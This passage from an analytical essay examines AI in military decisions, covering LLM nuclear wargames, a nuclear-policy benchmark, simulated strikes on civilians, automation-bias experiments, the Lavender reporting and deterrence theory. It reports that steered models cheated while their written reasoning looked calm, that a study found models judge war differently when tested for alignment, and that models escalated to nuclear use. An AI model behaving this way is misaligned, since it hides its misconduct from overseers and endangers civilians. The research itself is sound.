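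The argument about predictability depends on behaviour, so it doesn't require an answer to that question. Arkin expected that engineers could build robots without anger or panic. Anthropic's researchers found that the emotion patterns came mainly from the model's initial training text, and that later training changed how strongly the patterns activated. Engineers who want a language model without such patterns would have to find a way to remove them.

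Unlike human emotions, Claude's emotion-like patterns mostly reflect the text it is currently processing, and they fade when the subject changes. An officer who lost friends yesterday may still be angry today while working on something unrelated, but those losses would affect a model's advice about a truck only if they were in the prompt. A military prompt might well include them, though, and if every command post used the same model and received the same casualty report, the report could push all of their advice in the same direction.

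The influence can also be hard to see. When the researchers strengthened desperation in the model, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An officer who would notice a colleague shaking might not be able to tell from the model's explanation that anything was wrong.

No model in these experiments had to choose a military target. The closest study may be *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which reports that emotional steering changed the criterion an image-interpreting model used to judge hazards. Such a shift in a targeting system would resemble the change in the frightened soldier at the checkpoint, who needs less evidence before he fires.

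### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

In 2024 researchers began publishing studies of wargames, or simulated conflicts, in which language models made the decisions. Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented countries and found that most of them escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated clash between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, but later researchers took up the same question.

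In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident turned a nuclear move into a more extreme one.

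A model won by getting far enough ahead in territory, or by being ahead when the game ended. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had no deadline except a general 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

The deadlines reversed the ranking. This table leaves out the games in which a model played itself:

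| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Most of the change came from GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, its most extreme move in a typical game was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With a deadline, it typically went at least as far as threatening to destroy enemy cities. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude's own behaviour changed little, and it typically went as far as threatening cities in both conditions, but its win rate fell sharply when there were deadlines. It won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one.

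GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change in its behaviour. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made a similar mistake, because the model would have seemed cautious in those tests.

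This needn't resemble panic, because even a calm player who is losing and has no turns left might gamble, since waiting gains them nothing.

The stories changed along with the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. In one deadline scenario, the leader was told that defeat would destroy the regime and that all options must be considered. In another, the leader was told that survival required decisive nuclear action. However, GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a less apocalyptic contest over mining rights, so the threat of destruction probably isn't the whole explanation.

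The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as Claude's would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results also overlap, since three of Claude's defeats were GPT-5.2's victories. The reversal is a good reason to test models under deadlines, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in another setting.

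### Where the escalation comes from

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Researchers disagree about the reason.

Payne looks for an explanation mainly in the models, which behaved differently under the same rules. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewards answers human raters like, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that restraint. He can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training.

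*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the text models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or tolerate defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their enemies believing they would. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

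A third explanation is the design of the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the AI players set their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

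League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They propose keeping one model version and one scenario fixed while varying the goals and the type of move separately over a few hundred runs. If escalation appeared only when the model had an explicit goal, the earlier studies' results would reflect their game designs more than the models.

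The rules of Payne's simulation partly support their suggestion. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, so the game rewarded escalation. But GPT-5.2 played by the same rules and stayed restrained for whole games while losing, so the rules can't explain the differences between models.

The explanations are also compatible, since an order to win may start the escalation and the model may draw its moves from its training text. Even if League and Dawson are right, that would only partly reassure an army, because military orders almost always contain an objective. A staff officer who asks a model how to take the east bank, for example, has given it an objective.

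### Repeating one model

Running a model thousands of times does not settle such questions, because repetition does not remove systematic error. League and Dawson compare this with weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings would give a precise weight, but it would still be too high.

Averaging n independent runs divides the typical size of the noise by √n but does not change the bias. If a model recommends attacking the truck in 30% of 1,000 runs, its true rate under those conditions is almost certainly between 27% and 33%. The runs do not show whether that rate ought to be 5% or 60%.

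To detect bias in a model, a researcher needs something outside the model to compare it with, and there is almost no record of nuclear crises to check. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, historical cases and mathematically optimal play, but acknowledge that none of these would fully solve the problem. Comparing several models can reveal differences, but if they all learned from the same strategists, they may agree because they share a bias.

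Repetition is still worth the trouble, because it measures noise, which is what the argument for machines says they lack.

### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 were about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences that raised the pressure, creating 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

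In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, at 25%, and Gemini the most consistent, at 72%. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

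The 43% figure is compatible with a model usually giving the same answer to a question. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers to only about 44% of questions, since 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. The study also has no human results for comparison, and officers who answered the same question on five different days might vary just as much. But an officer who asks the model once cannot tell whether another run would contradict its answer.

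The more consistent models were not necessarily more restrained. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. In Payne's simulation, nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The two figures measure different things, because a game gives each side many chances to use a nuclear weapon, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered single questions with no opponent. Still, the gap fits the suggestion that the structure of a test strongly affects the results.

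Changing the country had a larger effect than adding pressure. When North Korea was the country deciding, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers on average, compared with 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that difference may reflect sound advice, since countries have different doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

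### Choosing a model

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons also varied by model, from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models come from China, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how often its model will recommend these actions.

Drinkall found large differences in a simulation closer to targeting. Six invented countries, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. They chose from 30 actions, which included strikes on military sites, on infrastructure that both soldiers and civilians use, and on plainly civilian places such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three older models and counted the runs in which any country attacked a civilian target:

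| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

Even Llama 3.1 rarely chose civilian targets, given that the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run, with up to three each per turn. But the menu clearly labelled civilian targets, so these strikes weren't cases of mistaken identity like the pipe truck. Moving the conflict between Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea made no significant difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets.

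The strikes also became more severe as the conflict went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian and shared target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the models' chosen strikes rose from about 17 in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look more careful than they were.

The results also varied within each model. GPT-4o attacked a civilian target in about ten of its roughly thirty runs. An army that tested it only once would have had a good chance of seeing no such attack.

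### What fixed settings can remove

The experiments reveal variation across repeated runs, across wordings and across models, and an army could reduce each of these in a different way.

Variation across runs comes largely from deliberate randomness. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score, and the software then draws one at random. Words with higher scores are more likely, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature, T:

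Probability of a word = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all words

Suppose the model must answer "attack" or "wait", and "attack" scores 0.4 higher. At a temperature of 1, it answers "attack" about 60% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. An army can therefore remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero. Small differences in how computers round numbers can still occasionally change the answer when the two scores are nearly equal.

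It isn't clear how much of the disagreement in the nuclear benchmark a temperature of zero would remove. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and also shuffled the order of the options for every run. Shuffling changes the prompt, so any disagreement it caused would remain at a temperature of zero.

Fixing the temperature also hides close calls from the officer, because the model that answered "attack" 60% of the time now always gives that answer. If "attack" is wrong, every command post that sends the same prompt gets the same wrong answer, whereas random variation would have given some of them a different one. An army could instead run the model 100 times and show the officer the split. That would also give a fairly stable result, and a split of 60 to 40 might persuade her to send another drone for a closer look.

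Lowering a model's temperature doesn't reduce variation across wordings. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to the same text, but it may still answer differently if an officer writes "we could take the east bank" instead of "we have lost the east bank". A standard form with fixed fields would help, especially if it kept out dramatic language. However, someone must still fill in the fields, and some details that change the advice, such as a deadline, are facts the officer can't leave out.

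Testing may be another source of variation. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect. If a model answers differently when someone is checking its values, good test results may not show how it will behave in a real headquarters.

The simplest way for an army to remove variation across models is to choose one and keep the same version. The army then gives up later improvements and has the same bias everywhere it uses the model, so a force that had picked Llama 3.1 in Drinkall's simulation would have accepted more strikes on civilians than one that had picked Gemini 2.5. Accepting an update is in effect changing models. The army also can't choose the models its allies or enemies use.

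This kind of consistency can be worthless. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have repeated history without regard to the current situation. Anyone, including the Russian player, could have predicted the invasion.

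## Human approval that no longer checks the machine

Armies that use language models and other decision-support systems usually keep a person in the loop to catch the software's mistakes, including those it would repeat at every command post. That person has to notice a mistake and be willing to overrule the software. If officers approve whatever the software recommends, it is in effect making the decisions, even though they are issued in an officer's name.

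### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a truck that the software has labelled a launcher, although she can see on her screen that it is carrying a pipe. She might also miss a bus pulling up beside a real launcher because the software gave no alert and she had stopped looking for herself.

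The opposite is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the crew of the Vincennes, who acted against correct information from their ship's computer. But the crew may have been confused about the data rather than distrustful of it.

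An army needs its officers to be sceptical of bad recommendations in particular. Telling them to be more sceptical in general can't solve both problems, because they would reject more bad recommendations but probably more good ones too.

Getting people to check the software's output becomes harder as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the software has been right about the last 200 trucks, an officer has gained nothing from checking them and may not check the next one.

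### Experiments on trusting AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to find out who relies on such advice. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

Participants first did five practice rounds and learned whether each answer was right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

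Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also know its limits. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

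However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment therefore shows who relies on AI more, without establishing whether that reliance is excessive.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and counted how often participants replaced their own answer with a wrong one from the AI.

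The cadets did this in 3.9% of their rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%, but those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate for both.

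These results are encouraging for armies, but they don't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. And none of them was tired, in danger or facing a queue of thousands of cases.

Both groups probably also benefited from committing to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's conclusion first and may never form her own opinion.

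Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the 45% probably includes many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Lavender

The best-known account of human reviewers who added little is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of the war in Gaza for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. The officers described a program called Lavender that, in the first weeks of the war, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

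According to these officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to check thoroughly why the program had chosen a person or to examine the underlying intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender made mistakes in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with no connection to an armed group. The attacks usually came at night, when the targets were at home with their families.

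Such a system was meant partly to speed up targeting. A 2021 book, which Abraham attributes to the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, proposed a machine to relieve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises interviews in the Guardian. One officer said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders shouted at the staff to bring them more targets.

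Another officer trusted the program for a reason that resembles Arkin's case for robots. Everyone there had lost people on 7 October, he said, and "the machine did it coldly", which made it easier. If these accounts are right, anger over those losses still affected how many targets commanders demanded and how little checking they accepted, and a program without feelings helped them act on that anger faster.

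The Israeli military disputes much of this. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

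Some of the disagreement may arise because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. But the two sides also disagree about what the software does. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the account of strike decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required in a target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to speed mattering more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

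The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, so it can't be treated as an average for the whole army. But it helps estimate how much checking is possible with a long list.

### The time a check takes

A Lavender user complained that the targets never ended and that there were always "another 36,000 waiting". Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, quote him in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay on why human approval may fail in fast wars. The time needed to review that many names depends on how long each one takes:

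36,000 × 20 seconds = 720,000 seconds = 200 hours

36,000 × 30 minutes = 18,000 hours

Ten analysts working 12 hours a day would finish the first kind of review in under two days and the second in 150 days. An analyst can check in 20 seconds that a target is a man, but she doesn't have time to read the intelligence on him, look for a second source or find out whether he shares a name with someone else.

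But an army could manage 18,000 hours of work. Fifty analysts could do it in 30 days, and 150 could in ten. So a commander with a list this long can still have it checked if he is willing to assign more people, wait longer or strike fewer targets.

### When review reduces mistakes

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Whether she does so well enough depends on three numbers:

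- e is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong.
- c is the share of the wrong recommendations that she rejects.
- f is the share of the correct recommendations that she rejects by mistake.

Without review, the force acts on every recommendation and makes a mistake in a share e of cases. With review, it still acts on the wrong recommendations that she misses, and it also loses the correct ones that she rejects:

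Errors with review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

This is less than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong, the rate that officers reported for Lavender. If the reviewer rejects 20% of the 100 wrong ones, she prevents 20 mistakes. To reduce the total number of mistakes, she must wrongly reject fewer than 20 of the 900 correct ones, or about 2.2%. If she rejects 5% of them, she prevents 20 mistakes but adds 45.

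The more accurate the software, the harder it is for human review to prevent more mistakes than it adds. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer still catches a fifth of those, she prevents two mistakes per 1,000 recommendations. Her review then reduces the total number of mistakes only if she rejects fewer than about 0.2% of the correct recommendations, and she is likely to check less carefully because the software is so good.

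So far, killing a civilian by mistake counts the same as letting a fighter go, which few people would accept. If a wrongful strike counts w times as much as a missed target, review helps when

w × e × c > (1 − e) × f

With the same 10% error rate and a reviewer who catches 20% of the wrong recommendations, the limit on f rises quickly:

| Weight of a wrongful strike (w) | Review helps if f is below |
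|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 11.1% |
| 9 | 20% |

In the last row, the limit on f equals c. A reviewer who rejected a random fifth of the names without looking at them would reject 20% of the wrong names and 20% of the correct ones, so she would break even. If w is above 9, random rejection is an improvement, because 100 wrongful strikes then outweigh 900 missed targets and the force would do better to discard the list than to act on all of it.

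A reviewer then has to do better than discarding the list, which is harder. If w is 20, the harm from striking nobody equals 900 missed targets. A reviewer who rejects 20 of the wrong names and 20 of the correct ones leaves 80 wrongful strikes and 20 missed targets, for a total harm of 80 × 20 + 20, or 1,620. One who rejects 90 of each reduces the total to 10 × 20 + 90, or 290. The list is worth using only with the second reviewer.

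A check can also pass the original test while missing most mistakes. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only if the person marked is a woman. If 5 of the 100 wrong names are women's, and the check rejects no correct names, it passes the test at any weight but leaves the other 95 mistakes in place.

None of this settles whether a strike is lawful, because a good average doesn't excuse an attacker who skips a feasible check.

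Nobody has published c or f for Lavender's reviewers, and the aircraft experiments don't provide values for a task like theirs. An army could measure both by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. It would need a foolproof way to remove those cases before anyone acted on them.

### What overloaded reviewers do

Reviewers' performance may also change from day to day, and Hill and Gerras argue from this that human approval will fail in intense, fast-moving wars. More sensors and drones will produce more decisions than people can make in time, and each delay will leave the next recommendation more out of date. The title of their essay refers to an American television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor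 sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got past them and orders the belt to go faster.

An overloaded officer could ask for help, but her colleagues would be overloaded too. She could give up, which military culture discourages. Hill and Gerras expect her to improvise instead, and they describe three ways of doing so:

- She bundles decisions, for example by approving 40 recommended strikes as one package. She is still formally in the loop, but she no longer knows what each strike involves.
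- She defers to the software and skips the checks that her orders require.
- She alters the system's settings without permission. She might shorten the summaries she receives, mark urgent decisions as routine, or let the software handle more cases by itself.

Each of these clears the queue, so it can easily become a habit. Her commander sees decisions arriving on time and may conclude that the arrangement works.

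This makes the whole system harder to predict than the software inside it. Suppose again that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. On a quiet day the reviewers catch 60 of them, and 40 wrongful strikes go ahead. On a busy day they catch 5, and 95 go ahead. A commander who knows the software's exact error rate still can't predict the number of wrongful strikes without knowing how busy the reviewers will be. Without reviewers, the number would be 100 every time, which is more predictable but worse than even the busy day.

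Reviewers are also likely to stop checking at the same time. During a major offensive, every command post gets busy at once, so officers who would normally catch different mistakes all stop checking on the same day. A flaw in the shared software can then affect all their decisions, as it would if there were no reviewers.

Unauthorised settings make the system's behaviour even harder to predict. If one officer has let the software act alone on some targets and another hasn't, two command posts with the same equipment will treat the same truck differently. Nobody will have tested either arrangement, and headquarters may not know that the two posts differ.

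Hill and Gerras add a psychological risk. They cite research in which people judged job applicants to be less human, for instance less capable of complex emotions, when told that an algorithm rather than an analyst had selected them. If reviewers see machine-selected targets the same way, they may be less reluctant to approve strikes on them. But hiring is very different from targeting, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect occurs there.

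They conclude that weapons which kill without human approval are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI that only gives advice. They say they take no pleasure in the argument.

The essay makes a prediction, and its evidence from war is mainly remarks by two Lavender users. Those remarks fit the prediction about deference well but fit the explanation less well, because the people on Lavender's list weren't fast-moving threats like missiles. The queue was long because the program had produced a long list and commanders wanted results quickly. Commanders could have changed both the length of the list and the pace they demanded.

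### Slowing down and shortening the list

The most direct reply to Hill and Gerras is to slow down whenever the enemy isn't forcing a quick decision. A Patriot crew facing an incoming missile may have only a minute to decide, but an officer planning to bomb a house can often take longer. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that an army can't excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure that its own choice of AI created.

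Waiting carries military risks, since a target may move or attack in the meantime. An army that takes half an hour over each decision may also lose to one that takes 20 seconds, and Hill and Gerras think this pressure for speed will prevail.

An army can also limit the number of recommendations. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities. If each check takes half an hour, 50 analysts working 12-hour days can check 1,200 names a day, so the software should send them no more than that. The simplest way to send fewer names is to raise the score a name needs to get on the list. If the scores are reasonably accurate, this also lowers the share of wrong names, but the list will leave out more real fighters.

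The US military is using AI to do targeting work with fewer staff, which saves money and time but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used an AI targeting system called Maven to match the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Human Rights Watch notes that some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths in that campaign on over-reliance on AI.

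### Better displays and training

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if their screens made them think before approving. An army could copy the aircraft experiments and have the officer record her own judgement before she sees the software's. It could also display the evidence for and against the software's conclusion beside it. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs encourage users to question and verify an output. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

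*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) assigns the job of making sure the display suits its users to "integrators", the staff who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators have to ensure that users understand what the system is showing them and can question it. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but the job is much the same in targeting.

The right display also depends on the reviewer's job. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, a policy paper on human control, attributes part of the problem to armies not deciding what that job is. It might be to correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, slow decisions down, or answer for the outcome. An officer who corrects errors needs time and the original evidence for each case. An officer who handles emergencies needs to see what the whole system is doing, and a stream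 of individual approvals would only distract her.

Slowing the pace can also go too far, because a reviewer who sees one case a day may be no more alert than one who sees a thousand. Bode points out that operators of air-defence systems often have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to decide within seconds.

Training is the remedy with the most experimental support, though that support is indirect. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled by wrong advice, and they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI might backfire, because people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Training would probably have to involve practice with the actual software, including cases where it fails.

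Better training would do little for officers whose orders don't ask them to check. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not operator bias. According to Abraham's sources, the army had approved Lavender's lists without requiring a thorough check. A better-trained officer might have wanted to spend half an hour on each name, but she would still have had thousands of names waiting and a commander shouting for more.

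## Deterrence and escalation when the opponent faces a machine

If overloaded officers approve whatever their software recommends, the enemy is in practice fighting the software and will try to work out how it behaves. An army has good reason to prevent this, since an enemy who knows a weapon's target profile can hide from it or trick it. But deterrence works only if the enemy expects an attack to bring more losses than gains, so an army that wants to deter attacks has to make those losses predictable.

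### Giving up the chance to back down

Suppose the army at the river crossing warns that it will shell any force that lands on its bank. The enemy may not believe this, because once its troops have landed, the general who made the threat may decide that a strip of riverbank isn't worth risking a larger war.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how bargainers can make such threats believable and gain an advantage by giving up some of their own choices. In one of his examples, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. He makes a binding bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying even $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet knows he will refuse to pay more.

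Software could make a general's threat more credible by removing his ability to back down. If a program shells anyone who lands and nobody can switch it off in time, the enemy gains nothing by betting that the general will lose his nerve. An officer who is free to reconsider makes the threat weaker, even if reconsidering would be wise.

However, the commitment can deter the enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Otherwise the army has given up its flexibility for nothing. It is hard to convince an enemy of a commitment made in software, because nobody can tell by looking at a gun whether it needs an officer's approval to fire, and a general who says he has removed the off switch may be lying. The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), if the system detected signs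 of a nuclear explosion and found that the military leadership no longer existed, three officers in a bunker were to launch small rockets that would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining missiles. The Soviet government did not announce the system, and if the Americans didn't know about it, it can't have deterred them.

Two sides can also bind themselves to incompatible positions. If Schelling's seller has made a similar bet never to accept less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have been happy with $18,000. Similarly, if two armies try to prevent a battle by each programming their guns to fire on anyone who lands on the same island, and both land, the guns will start a battle.

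### Leaving something to chance

Some threats, such as nuclear war over a river crossing, are too terrible to believe because carrying them out would also destroy the government that made them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) suggests threatening a risk of disaster instead. If a man in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", his companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, she has reason to worry, because it may tip over even if he doesn't want it to.

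A small war between nuclear powers can work the same way. Neither side wants it to grow, but it might, because of a false alarm or a misunderstood order. Schelling insists that this risk has to be partly outside the threatener's control. Keeping the enemy unsure whether you will choose to retaliate isn't enough, because he may guess that you won't.

Much of the risk comes from human weakness. Schelling's list of causes includes panic, faulty information, misuse of authority, and who happens to be present when leaders decide. Fear and disagreement help to deter the enemy here, although advocates of autonomous weapons treat them as defects. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists appearing irrational, along with binding oneself, among the main ways to make a threat plausible.

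But a machine can also introduce chance. Schelling's ideal device is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of starting a total war, and its owner can't stop it until the enemy complies. He suggests that the device may be less dangerous the more automatic it is, because the enemy has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve. Uncertainty can therefore remain after people are removed, but engineers would have to build it in deliberately.

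### A known threshold

How much uncertainty an army needs depends on what the enemy stands to gain and lose. Suppose a probing attack gains him 10 if the defender ignores it and costs him 30 if she answers. If p is the probability of an answer, then

Expected gain = 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p

This is negative once p is above 25%, so a sensible enemy stays at home.

Suppose a commander wants to send small groups of drones across a river. The officer on the other side responds to about 30% of small incursions, depending on her mood and what else is happening, and responds to larger ones more often. His expected payoff from each small incursion is −2, so he sends none, even though she would ignore most of them.

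The army then replaces her with a program that responds to any incursion of five or more drones and ignores anything smaller. If the enemy learns the rule, the program will deter large incursions more reliably than the officer did. But he can now send four drones every night, gaining 10 each time, or 300 in a month.

The officer does better here only because she answers 30% of small probes, which is above the limit. If she answered 10%, the opponent would gain 6 on average and keep probing. The army could also deter every deliberate probe by setting the program's threshold at one drone, but the program would then fire at a drone that had drifted across in fog.

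Keeping the threshold secret helps less than one might expect. Suppose the enemy knows only that it is from one to ten drones, with each number equally likely. Sending six at once would have a 60% chance of triggering a response, so he starts with two, at 20%. If nothing happens, the threshold must be from three to ten, so sending three drones next has only a one in eight chance of triggering a response. By adding one drone a night, he can reach six without the risk exceeding 20% on any night. His total chance of triggering a response is still 60%, but each step is worth taking at the time. He also learns from every unanswered probe that he can safely send that number again.

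The opponent can't do this with an officer who has an independent 30% chance of responding each time. As Schelling notes, surviving one round of Russian roulette is little reason to think the next will be safer.

The army could get the same effect by programming the software to answer 30% of small incursions at random. The enemy could then know the exact policy without being able to exploit it. This seems to be the best solution in this example, but a government might not want to explain that it killed people because of a random number.

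Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who said that deterring the Russians took only 5% credibility of American retaliation, while reassuring the Europeans took 95%. In the probing example, 5% would be enough if a response made the enemy lose 19 times what he stood to gain. But a 5% chance of help would hardly reassure an ally whose cities depended on it.

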